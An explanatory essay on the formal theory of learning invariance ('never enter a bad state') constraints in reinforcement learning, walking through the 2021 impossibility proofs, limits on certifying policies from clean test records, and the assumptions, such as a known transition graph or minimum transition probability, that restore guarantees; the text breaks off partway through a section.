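# What the unlearnability of invariance properties implies for learning AI safety constraints

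## What "never enter a bad state" means and what a learner can promise

An invariance property requires a condition to hold at every step of a process, forever. Two examples are "the robot arm never strikes a person" and "the agent never sends a password outside the company network". Engineers routinely prove such properties for programs and circuits whose workings they know. But when nobody knows the environment in advance, a system has to learn from experience how to behave in it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for that situation. An algorithm, called the learner, tries actions, observes what follows, and works out a rule for choosing later actions.

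No learner can guarantee near-optimal satisfaction of an invariance property after a fixed number of interactions with an unknown and unrestricted environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, and Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved it independently in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. A machine with two states is enough to explain most of the technical terms in this result.

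### A machine with two buttons

The machine is either in the state *ok* or in the state *bad*, and it starts in *ok*. It has two buttons, left and right. One of them always leaves the machine in *ok*. The other leaves it there with probability 1 − p, and with probability p the machine slips into *bad*, where it stays whatever anyone presses afterwards. The learner knows all of this except which button is the slippery one and how large p is. (The machines in the two proofs are slightly larger. In the one that Yang and colleagues draw, for instance, the good button also leads somewhere, with the same small probability p, namely to a state that the run never leaves again.)

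This is a very small Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. In reinforcement learning, the learner is usually assumed to know the states and actions but not the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) still makes this assumption.

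A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing the next action based on the history so far. "Always left" and "left ten times, then right forever" are both policies. Following a policy in an MDP produces an infinite run through the MDP's states, and the policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that this run meets the requirement. An optimal policy has the highest satisfaction probability possible in the MDP.

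Suppose the left button of the two-button machine is the slippery one. "Always right" never slips and has satisfaction probability 1. "Left ten times, then right forever" has satisfaction probability (1 − p)^10, which is close to 1 when p is small. "Always left" survives n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so its satisfaction probability over an infinite run is 0. Tossing a fair coin at every step also gives a satisfaction probability of 0, because the slippery button still comes up infinitely often.

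The table gives the probability that "always left" avoids *bad*, for different values of p and different lengths of time.

| p | First 100 steps | First million steps | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 0 |

In the column for 100 steps, a tiny change in p changes the value only slightly, but in the last column the value drops from 1 to 0 as soon as p is above zero. Much of the trouble with learning invariance properties comes from that drop, because a learner can only estimate p.

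### Always, eventually, and requirements with a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements on infinite runs, which computer scientists first used to verify programs. Its formulas combine labels that are true or false in each state, such as *bad* or *goal*, with "not" (written ¬), "and", "or" and a few operators for time. The two operators needed here are G and F. G ("always") means that what follows it is true now and at every later step, so G ¬bad means that the run is never in a bad state. F ("eventually") means that what follows it is true now or at some later step, so F goal means that the run reaches a goal state at some point.

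Yang and colleagues take their examples from standard control exercises. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is G up, since the pole must always stay up. Getting a weak car to the top of a hill is F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up, meaning that from some moment on the pendulum stays up.

The two simple formulas behave in opposite ways when somebody watches a run. If the machine enters *bad* at step 40, the run has violated G ¬bad, and nothing that happens later can change that. *Variations on Safety*, a 2014 survey by Kupferman, uses the term "bad prefix" for a finite beginning of a run after which every continuation violates the requirement. A safety property is a requirement for which every violating run has a bad prefix. After a million steps in *ok*, the machine may still enter *bad* at the next one, so no finite record of good behaviour can establish that the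 run satisfies G ¬bad. An observer may know that the machine can no longer reach *bad*, say because somebody has cut the wire to the slippery button, but that knowledge comes from how the machine works, not from the record of the run.

The reverse holds for F goal. We can tell that a run has succeeded as soon as it reaches the goal, but we can never tell that it has failed, because it might still reach the goal later. F goal is a guarantee property (Kupferman's term is "co-safety"), meaning that every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning that ensures this, however the run continues. "Guarantee" is the established name for this class of properties and doesn't refer to what a learner can guarantee.

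Invariance properties are the simplest safety properties because the current state alone is enough to detect a violation. Kupferman's example of a safety property, that every message sent receives an acknowledgement in the next cycle, requires checking two consecutive steps. In their 2021 papers, Alur and colleagues define a safety specification as the requirement to stay within an allowed set at every step, which is an invariance property, whereas Yang and colleagues use "safety" for the wider class. The wider sense is more common in verification.

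A requirement is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run meets it. For example, "no bad state in the first 100 steps" is finitary with a horizon of 100, because later steps cannot change whether the run meets it.

The finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. If H steps always settle the question, then both violation and satisfaction show up within H steps, so the property belongs to both classes. For the converse, suppose a requirement belongs to both classes but no horizon settles it. Then there are undecided beginnings of every length. Each beginning has only finitely many possible next steps, so at least one first step must have undecided continuations of every length, after it at least one second step must have them too, and so on. Following these steps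 forever gives an infinite run whose beginnings are all undecided. But if this run meets the requirement, some finite beginning already settled that, and if it violates the requirement, a bad prefix did. Both cases are contradictions, so a horizon must exist. Kupferman and Moshe Vardi reached the same result through topology in *On bounded specifications* (2001) and showed how to find such a horizon from the formula.

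G ¬bad is not a guarantee property and F goal is not a safety property, so neither is finitary. In Yang and colleagues' classification, a property is learnable exactly when it is finitary.

### Probably approximately correct

The transitions a learner samples depend on chance, so it can't be expected to always find the best policy. The standard requirement, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), is weaker. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, for example 0.05 and 0.01. After sampling some number N of transitions, a learner with a PAC guarantee outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the optimum.

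The demand is strict because N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, which nobody knows beforehand. N may depend on ε, δ, the number of states and actions, and the requirement, but the same N has to work for every environment of that size. In the two-button machine, this means fixing N without knowing whether p is one in ten or one in a billion. Yang and colleagues also require that N grow no faster than a polynomial in the sizes, 1/ε and 1/δ. In Alur and colleagues' version, the learner outputs a policy after every interaction, and N bounds how many of these policies may ever fall short of the optimum by more than ε.

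Learners with PAC guarantees do exist for the usual kind of objective in reinforcement learning, where the designer assigns a numerical reward to each transition and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so that the distant future counts for little. Suppose entering *bad* gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99 and p is one in a million. Pressing the slippery button forever then has an expected discounted total of about −0.0001. A learner that cannot tell the two buttons apart is therefore close to optimal for discounted reward, but it may have no chance of satisfying G ¬bad.

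A PAC guarantee also only compares the learned policy with the best one available, which may be poor. If both buttons of the machine were slippery, every policy would have satisfaction probability 0 and would therefore be optimal, so the learner would meet the guarantee without preventing anything. The definition also doesn't penalize what happens while the learner is collecting samples. Palasamudram and colleagues work with a different kind of guarantee, convergence in the limit, in which the learned policies approach the optimum with probability one as learning goes on, but with no bound on how long this takes.

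### Two ways to get at the environment

How much a learner can find out depends on how it may interact with the environment. The more realistic form of access is acting with resets. The learner starts in the initial state, and each action moves it to a next state determined by the environment. It can return to the initial state at any point. Alur and colleagues reduce this to two commands, "step" and "reset", and note that the simulator behind them can be a physical system such as a robot. They expect their result to hold without resets too, but do not prove it.

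The more permissive form is the generative model, which lets the learner name any state and action and receive a next state drawn with the true probabilities. A warehouse robot might need forty correct turns to reach the one corridor with a slippery floor, but with a generative model the learner can query that corridor directly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this separates learning from the need to explore. The generative model is mostly a theoretical device. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, a 2023 paper on training in simulators, describes acting from the start as the form that resembles learning in the real world. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several intermediate forms, including a simulator that can return to any state the learner has already visited.

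Better access to the environment, such as a good simulator, does not remove the impossibility. Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for learners with a generative model, which can ask about any state. A learner that acts and resets is a special case that asks only about the state it is in. The two-button machine shows why the extra freedom helps so little, since the learner is already in the only state worth asking about.

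### Four tasks that go by the same name

"Learning a safety constraint" can mean any of four tasks, and the 2021 proofs directly address only one, which is learning a policy for a known requirement. In that task, the designer has specified G ¬bad, the learner is told whether each state is bad, and only the transition probabilities are unknown.

Learning which states are bad is a separate problem. It arises when nobody can write the label down, for instance because "harmful" has no definition that a program could check, and the learner has to infer it from examples or human judgements. The theorems do not address this problem, since they assume the learner is given the labels. They imply that solving it would not be enough, because a learner with a perfect list of bad states still faces the problem of the two buttons.

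Certifying a fixed policy means checking whether a proposed policy, such as "always left", meets the requirement with, say, probability 0.9. The theorems are about choosing a policy, so they don't directly cover this question, but the same difficulty arises. Suppose a tester presses the left button 1,000 times and sees no slip. The policy is perfect if p is 0, but if p is one in 100,000, its satisfaction probability is 0 and the tester would still see no slip 99 times out of 100. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca et al., 2015) makes a similar distinction for systems that make no choices. Sampled runs alone can support statistical statements about the first 1,000 steps, but for a requirement without a time limit, the paper's method also requires the smallest non-zero transition probability.

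When the learner is a real robot or an agent with access to real accounts, most people probably have in mind the task of staying safe during learning. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, treats safe exploration as a separate category, in which outside knowledge changes how the learner explores, possibly slowing its learning. The PAC definition does not require safe exploration. A learner may enter *bad* ten thousand times, reset after each, and still satisfy the definition with the policy it finally outputs. In the two-button machine, staying safe during learning conflicts with learning a safe policy, because the learner can prove that a button is slippery only by observing a slip.

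## The proofs that no finite sample suffices

Both impossibility proofs use a pair of environments that require opposite policies but, with high probability, produce identical data. A learner cannot tell which environment it is in, so any policy it chooses performs poorly in at least one of them.

### Two environments, one set of data

Yang and colleagues build their pair of environments from a machine with three states: *start*, *haven* and *bad* (g, h and q in the paper). In *start*, pressing either button leaves the machine there with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the good button moves it to *haven* and the other button moves it to *bad*, and the machine never leaves either state. The left button is the good one in the first environment, and the right button in the second. The learner knows all of this except p and which environment it is in.

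Since both buttons lead out of *start* with the same probability, every run eventually leaves it under any policy. Runs that reach *haven* satisfy both F haven and G ¬bad, and runs that reach *bad* violate both. The two requirements therefore have the same satisfaction probability under every policy, so a proof for one also applies to the other. Yang and colleagues give the proof for F haven and note that the "never" requirement, G ¬bad, has the same problem.

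Suppose the learner has taken N samples and none of them left *start*. Its data from *start* then consist of entries such as "left, stayed" and "right, stayed", and any such record is equally probable in both environments. Samples from *haven* or *bad* don't help distinguish the environments, because those states behave identically in both. The learner therefore outputs the same policy in both environments or, if it randomizes, chooses each policy with the same probability in both.

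Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to one. The run leaves *start* at some step, and the timing doesn't depend on which button the policy presses. Leaving on a left press leads to *haven* in the first environment and to *bad* in the second, and leaving on a right press does the reverse. The satisfaction probability is therefore the probability of leaving on a left press in the first environment, and of leaving on a right press in the second. A policy that always presses left scores 1 and 0, and one that presses left nine times out of ten scores 0.9 and 0.1. The optimum is 1 in both environments, so for any tolerance ε below one half, no policy is within ε of the optimum in both.

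Without having observed an exit, then, the learner fails at least half the time in at least one of the environments. The probability of observing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. In the worse environment, the learner's overall failure probability is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N, while a PAC guarantee allows at most δ. Solving ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ for N gives the bound:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

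For small p, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/(2δ))/p. With δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand, 2.3 million if p is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Tightening δ tenfold, to 0.005, doubles these numbers. The tolerance ε does not appear in the formula, so a designer who accepts a satisfaction probability of 0.51 faces the same bound as one who wants 0.99.

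The guarantee is impossible because the designer has to fix N before knowing p. Suppose the designer allows a billion samples. If p is one in ten billion, the learner observes an exit less than 10 percent of the time, and in one of the two environments it fails at least 45 percent of the time. No formula for N in terms of ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions can avoid this, because the required N grows without limit as p approaches zero while those four quantities stay the same. The 2021 definition of learnability requires the formula to be polynomial. The proof doesn't depend on that condition, and Yang (2025) drops it in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*. If the designer knew that p is at least 0.001, about 2,300 samples would be enough for this pair, because one exit identifies the good button and the learner can guess at random in the rare case that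 it sees no exit.

### From one formula to every formula without a deadline

To extend the bound to all non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues look for what they call an uncommittable word. A word is an infinite sequence of labels, such as *ok, ok, ok* and so on. An uncommittable word begins with a finite sequence and then repeats a block forever, but after any number of repetitions, a different continuation could still change whether the word satisfies the formula.

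The uncommittable word *ok* forever satisfies G ¬bad, and the uncommittable word *no goal* forever violates F goal. The pendulum formula, F G up, has uncommittable words that satisfy it and others that violate it. After a thousand steps up or a thousand steps down, the pendulum can still switch to the other position and stay there.

Yang and colleagues use such a word to build a larger version of the three-state machine. A loop of states whose labels spell out the repeating block replaces *start*. At the end of each round, the machine begins another round with probability 1 − p and leaves the loop with probability p, by an exit that depends on the button. The first exit leads to a continuation that satisfies the formula, and the second leads to one that violates it. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the first exit, so every policy satisfies the formula with the same probability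 as it would satisfy F haven, and the same bound on N holds.

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads labels one at a time and accepts or rejects an infinite sequence according to which of its own states recur forever. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind. If the formula is not a guarantee property, its automaton has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. Without such a path, every run that entered an accepting cycle would be certain to satisfy the formula, so success would always show after finitely many steps and the formula would be a guarantee property. The word is built from the path into the accepting cycle, the cycle itself, the path out of it and the rejecting cycle. The same argument with accepting and rejecting swapped handles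 formulas that are not safety properties. Since a formula that belongs to both classes is finitary, every other formula has an uncommittable word of one kind or the other.

### Why a deadline removes the obstacle

A finitary formula has no uncommittable word, because nothing can change the verdict after H steps. Yang and colleagues prove that these formulas are learnable by turning them into an ordinary reward problem. A finite automaton keeps track of how much of the requirement the run has met. The learner treats the state of the environment and the state of the automaton as one combined state and receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. The expected reward over H steps then equals the satisfaction probability, and Dann and colleagues had already published a PAC algorithm for rewards over a fixed horizon in *Policy Certificates* (2019). With S combined states and A actions, the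 number of samples it needs is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

(S·A·H³/ε² + S²·A·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

Here, p does not appear. Learning can still be demanding, since in the worst case the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Yang illustrates the boundary of what is learnable with a robot on a slippery grid with some water. "Reach the goal and never step on water" is not learnable, but it becomes learnable if the robot only has to reach the goal within 15 steps and avoid water during that time.

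In the two-button machine, small slip probabilities stop mattering once there is a deadline. Take the requirement "no bad state in the first 100 steps", with ε and δ both 0.05. If the slip probability p is at most 0.0005, even the slippery button slips within 100 presses with a probability of at most 0.05, so either button is good enough. If p is larger, 6,000 presses of the slippery button produce a slip with a probability above 95 percent. A learner can therefore press left up to 6,000 times, choose right if it observes a slip, and choose left otherwise. For a deadline of a million steps, the same method needs 60 million presses. The number of presses grows in proportion to the deadline, so no number is large enough when there is no deadline.

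Yang later proved more generally that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is continuous and computable. Continuity means that two runs have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough. G ¬bad is not continuous. A run that stays in *ok* forever has value 1, but a run that matches it for a million steps and then enters *bad* has value 0.

### A second proof, from fragility

Alur and colleagues prove the result for invariance properties differently. They call a requirement robust if a small enough error in the model of an environment causes only a small loss. Precisely, for every environment and every tolerance ε, there is a margin such that if every transition probability in the model is within that margin of the true one, an optimal policy for the model is within ε of optimal in the true environment. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, but invariance properties are not, as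 Littman and five co-authors had already observed in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017).

In Alur and colleagues' example, the agent can stay safe forever by repeating one action, while the other action leads to certain failure. If a model of this environment wrongly gives the first action a one-in-a-trillion risk, repeating it forever is certain to fail in the model, and every optimal policy for the model chooses the other action at some point. In the true environment, such a policy satisfies the safety property with probability 0, although always repeating the first action would satisfy it with probability 1. Any learner that works from estimated probabilities can make this mistake, because estimates always have some margin of error.

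For the theorem about learning, Alur and colleagues use a pair of environments that we can picture as two rooms. In the first room, the action "stay" keeps the agent there, and the action "go" moves it permanently to the second room. In one of the rooms, each step the agent remains there leads to the bad state with probability p, but the learner does not know which room it is.

A policy that does well when the second room leaks must almost never go there. It therefore stays in the first room forever with high probability, and fails if the first room is the leaky one. Any policy with a satisfaction probability of at least 1 − ε in one environment has a satisfaction probability of at most ε in the other, so no policy is near-optimal in both, as in the three-state machine.

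The two constructions treat indecisive policies differently. The table gives satisfaction probabilities, where "stay" corresponds to the left button and "go" to the right.

| Policy | Three states, left is good | Three states, right is good | Two rooms, first leaks | Two rooms, second leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, or always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right, or go at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
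| Fair coin at every step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/(1 + p) | 0 |
| One coin toss at the start, then stick to the result | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the three-state machine, mixing the two actions only matters until the run leaves *start*. After that, the run is permanently safe or permanently unsafe, and a fair coin makes the two outcomes equally likely. In the two rooms, a policy that tosses a coin at every step eventually chooses "go" with probability one. It therefore fails almost surely if the second room leaks, but is nearly ideal if the first room leaks, because the agent soon moves to the safe room. A single toss at the start gives a one-half probability of staying safe in all four cases, and without evidence no policy can guarantee a higher probability in both environments of a pair.

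The proof then proceeds by contradiction. Suppose some learner had a PAC guarantee that, with probability at least 0.9, at most N of all the policies it ever outputs fall short. Let it run for K = 2N + 1 steps, and let p be small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, no leak appears in K steps. For N = 1,000, p = 0.00005 is small enough. In each environment, the probability is then at least 0.8 that no leak appears and at most N of the K policies fall short.

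But the learner could equally well produce a history without leaks in a third environment, where neither room leaks. In that environment, the probability that at most N of the K policies are poor for the first environment would be at least 0.8, and so would the probability that at most N are poor for the second. But each of the 2N + 1 policies is poor for at least one of the two, so these events exclude each other. They therefore cannot both have a probability of at least 0.8, so no such learner exists.

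### How far each theorem reaches

Yang and colleagues describe the theorem of Alur and colleagues as a weaker version of their own, which is right as far as the range of formulas goes. Alur and colleagues prove that the class of safety specifications has no PAC learner, which requires only one specification on which every learner fails. Yang and colleagues prove that each non-finitary formula has no PAC learner, which is how they find the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas. Their theorem also covers learners with a generative model.

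Alur and colleagues rule out a broader class of learners in one respect. Their definition allows the N poor policies to occur at any time, so the learner never has to determine when it has finished. A learner that meets Yang and colleagues' definition could also meet this one by repeating its final policy forever. Yang and colleagues say that they could adapt their own proof to this definition. For G ¬bad, these differences hardly matter, and the two theorems establish essentially the same result.

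Alur and colleagues also prove that no translation of the requirement into discounted rewards is robust if it works one step at a time and does not use the transition probabilities.

### An experiment with fifteen algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms depend on p in practice. They combined five published ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, and ran the resulting fifteen algorithms on the three-state machine with the formula F haven. They used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, they repeated the learning many times and recorded how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of the optimum.

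For every value of p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. When p was smaller, it took more samples to reach the same success rate. A user who doesn't know p therefore cannot infer the success rate from the number of samples.

The paper describes the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 as growing "exponentially" as p falls, but the bound grows only like 1/p. For δ = 0.1, it rises from about 15 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The wording probably comes from the spacing of the experiment's five values of p. Each value is smaller than the one before by a factor of about 3.2, so growth like 1/p multiplies the required samples by about 3.2 at every step, which is exponential in the number of steps. Growth that is exponential in 1/p would be a much stronger claim. The theorem doesn't imply it, and five values spanning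 a factor of 100 would be weak evidence for it.

The second test environment was a grid on which the robot fails to move with probability p, where p was between 0.6 and 0.9. Even the rarest transition has probability 0.1, so this test has little bearing on rare events. Both tests used "eventually" formulas. On the three-state machine, the "never" version has the same satisfaction probabilities, but the experiment did not test an algorithm learning G ¬bad directly.

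### What a clean test record can certify

The same reasoning limits what anyone can certify about a fixed policy. Suppose a certifier watches a policy for N steps and then decides whether to approve it, where approval is supposed to mean that the policy satisfies G ¬bad with probability at least 0.9. To be useful, the certifier should usually approve a policy with no hazard, say 95 percent of the time. Now consider a policy with a constant hazard rate of 0.01/N per step. It will eventually enter a bad state with probability 1, so the certifier should reject it. But it has a probability of about 0.99 of completing N steps without entering a bad state, and the certifier can't distinguish that record from one produced by a policy with no hazard. The certifier will therefore approve it about 94 percent of the time. Testing for longer only lowers the hazard rate at which this happens.

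A clean record does support an upper limit on the hazard rate. If the rate were above 3/N, the probability of N clean steps would be below 5 percent, so a million clean steps rule out rates above three in a million at the usual 95 percent confidence. The rate could still be two in a million, in which case the policy would have about an 86 percent chance of entering a bad state within the next million steps.

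Whether a long clean record makes a hazard of zero probable depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Suppose a tester starts with even odds that the hazard is zero. If the tester spreads the other half of the probability evenly over all rates between 0 and 1, then 1,000 clean steps raise the probability of zero hazard to 0.999. If the tester instead spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a trillion up to 1, the same 1,000 steps raise the probability only to about 0.58. A tester who gave zero hazard no probability at the start will never give it any.

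Eventual failure is certain only if the hazard does not shrink too quickly. In a finite MDP, under a policy that considers only the current state, the hazard can't keep shrinking toward zero, because the run ends up moving among a fixed set of states forever, and if any of these carries a chance of entering a bad state, the run will eventually enter one. A policy with memory might press the slippery button with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, which gives it a good chance of surviving forever. But someone who observes only N steps can't check that the hazard will keep shrinking.

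### Where the theorems stop

Both theorems concern guarantees that hold in every environment of a given size. A learner without such a guarantee may still do well in most environments, or in all the ones it ever encounters. In the proofs, N samples are too few only when p is small compared with 1/N, and neither paper estimates how often real environments contain a transition that rare and that consequential. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms for LTL requirements work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states. They suggest realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

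"Forever" may also be the wrong requirement. A machine with a hazard rate of one in a billion per step is certain to violate G ¬bad if it runs forever, but if its owner scraps it after a million steps, the chance that it enters a bad state is only 0.1 percent. However, a manufacturer who sells a million such machines, each scrapped at the same age, should expect about a thousand failures.

In both proofs, the learner knows the labels, fully observes the current state, and faces only finitely many states. Neither theorem quantifies how much harder the task becomes without these advantages.

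The two theorems also don't imply that any particular system is unsafe. In the three-state machine, a learner that has observed no exit and guesses a button will output a perfectly safe policy half the time, but no one can tell from its data whether the policy is safe.

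## What has to be assumed for a guarantee to return

Both impossibility proofs rely on a transition that may be arbitrarily rare. Some guarantees return if the designer already knows which transitions exist, or knows a positive lower bound on their probabilities. How much this knowledge helps depends on whether the environment allows perfect safety.

### Perfect safety depends only on the transition graph

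The transition graph of an MDP records which next states are possible after each action, but not how probable they are. In a finite MDP, the graph alone determines whether some policy avoids bad states forever with probability 1, and a simple procedure finds such a policy if there is one. The procedure starts with all the states that aren't bad. It removes every action that could lead outside this set, however improbably, and then every state that has no actions left. Removing a state can make other actions unsafe, so both steps are repeated until nothing changes. The remaining states form the largest safe set, and an agent that starts there and uses only the remaining actions can never leave.

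If the procedure removes the initial state, no policy is perfectly safe. In a removed state, every action has some chance of leading to a bad state or to a state removed earlier, so any policy has some chance of reaching a bad state within a few steps. The size of these chances doesn't affect the safe set, so a slip probability of 0.1 gives the same set as one of a trillionth. In the three-state machine, the graph shows which button leads to *haven*, so a learner that has the graph needs no samples.

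A similar fact holds for reaching a target. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows that a fixed policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state exactly when the graph contains a path to the target from every state. Its certificates for this property assign each state a number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the run reaches the target. Without further knowledge of the environment, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to learn such a certificate, or even to check a proposed one.

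Knowing the graph is no longer enough when perfect safety is impossible. Suppose the three-state machine leaves *start* with probability p whichever button is pressed. With one button, nine exits out of ten lead to *haven* and the rest to *bad*. With the other, one in ten leads to *haven* and the rest to *bad*. Swapping the buttons leaves the graph unchanged but reverses which policy is optimal. The learner has to observe some exits to tell the buttons apart, and if p is small enough, it will probably observe none.

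The proof in Fu and Topcu's *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014) requires the learned model to have the true graph and the true labels, and the sample bound also depends on a finite horizon T. Yang and colleagues describe T as the time until the environment reaches a steady state, which is generally unknown. Fu and Topcu argue that the learner must have identified the graph once it has visited every state often enough, but it can still miss a rare transition. Accordingly, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, list the graph among the things that Fu and Topcu's method must be given in advance.

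Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, assume that the graph and a lower bound on the transition probabilities are known. They point out that for a pure safety constraint, the designer can first restrict the agent to safe states and actions and then run an ordinary learning algorithm. One reason they give for assuming a known graph is that somebody may already have observed the system's qualitative behaviour. This is a weak reason where safety is concerned, because the safe set depends on which transitions do not exist, and observation cannot rule a transition out.

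### Finding the graph when p_min is known

The smallest non-zero transition probability in an environment is called p_min. Suppose the designer knows that it is at least 0.01. Every transition is then either impossible or happens at least once in a hundred attempts on average. If an action has some particular successor, the probability of missing it in n attempts is at most 0.99^n. To push this below δ = 0.001, the learner needs

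n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 688

visits to that state and action. So about 690 visits rule out one given unseen successor.

The learner can use the union bound to rule out all unseen successors at once. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For example, an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state-action pairs. Each pair has at most 100 successors, because their probabilities are at least 0.01 each and add up to 1. The learner can therefore miss at most a million transitions, and allowing each an error probability of one in a billion keeps the total at or below one in a thousand. This raises the required number of visits from 688 to about 2,060 per pair, or 20.6 million samples in total. Checking a million transitions takes only three times as many visits per pair as checking one, because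 the number of visits grows with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

With a probability of at least 0.999, the learner now has the complete graph, and the procedure above then finds a perfectly safe policy if one exists. The remaining chance of an unlucky sample is at most 0.001. It doesn't grow over time, because if the graph is right, the policy stays equally safe however long it runs.

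The same counting can certify a fixed policy. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, the tester watches a run until it seems to be circling in a closed set, which is a set of states that the run can't leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state without an exit give 99 percent confidence that the set is closed. If the set contains no bad state, the tester can stop and count the infinite run as a success. A run may circle in several sets before it settles in the last one, so the required number of visits rises with each new candidate set to keep the total error within its limit.

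These figures assume that the learner or the run reaches each state often enough, which may be hard for a learner that must act from the initial state. If the only path to a state takes five steps, each with probability 0.01, one attempt in ten billion reaches it on average. Akshay and colleagues face a similar exponential requirement for a different reason. They compute their certificate from an estimated model, and for a path of length D their proof requires an accuracy of about (p_min/2)^D. They leave open whether this accuracy is necessary. In seven test environments, they computed a certificate on one model and then changed the probabilities slightly. The condition in their theorem failed in three environments, but the certificate remained valid in all seven.

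### Error bounds that may turn out empty

When the best policy is only fairly safe, the learner has to estimate probabilities as well as find the graph. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm for this that samples runs of the MDP. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists the inputs to this kind of algorithm: the initial state, a test for target states, the available actions and an upper bound on their number, a way to sample next states, and a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Learners in the 2021 impossibility theorems have all of these except the lower bound on the transition probabilities.

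The 2014 algorithm is of theoretical interest only. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) calculates that it would need about 10^338 steps before its first update on a standard test model with 272 states. The paper's own algorithm often gives useful results within minutes. It estimates the probability of ever reaching a given set of states. If those are the bad states, one minus that estimate is the estimated probability of avoiding them forever.

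The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on this probability, starting at 0 and 1. It estimates the probability of each observed transition cautiously, as the observed frequency minus a margin that shrinks as samples accumulate. These estimates add up to less than 1. To compute the upper bound, the algorithm assumes that all of the missing probability leads to the target, and for the lower bound it assumes that none does. In one example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. Suppose one of five samples reaches the target and four reach the dead end. At an error probability of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the algorithm assigns the dead end a probability of only 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on reaching the target falls to 0.68. After 500 samples, the interval between the bounds is about 0.1 wide.

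For safety, p_min matters most when a run keeps cycling among harmless states. Without p_min, the upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state would stay at 1 however long the run continued, because an unseen exit could still lead to one. With p_min, the algorithm lowers the bound to 0, but only after it has visited the harmless states often enough to rule out any exit whose probability is at least p_min.

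The user can stop the algorithm at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. But the interval may be as wide as 1, which excludes nothing. Yang and colleagues classify this as a best-effort guarantee. The table shows the width after 30 minutes for five of the sixteen systems that Ashok and colleagues tested. One version of the algorithm received only p_min, while the other also received the number of successors of each action, so it could detect when it had observed them all.

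| System | States | Width with successor counts | Width with p_min alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | practically 0 | 0.87 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | practically 0 | 1 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

With p_min alone, five of the sixteen intervals had width 1, while with successor counts none was wider than 0.1. As *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) and others argue, p_min is a relatively light assumption, especially compared with knowing the whole graph. However, it also gives much weaker guarantees.

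### Recurrence time and the ω-PAC algorithm

Perez and colleagues replace p_min with a measure of how quickly runs settle down. The ε-recurrence time of a system without choices is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed set twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such value over all policies that choose a fixed action in each state.

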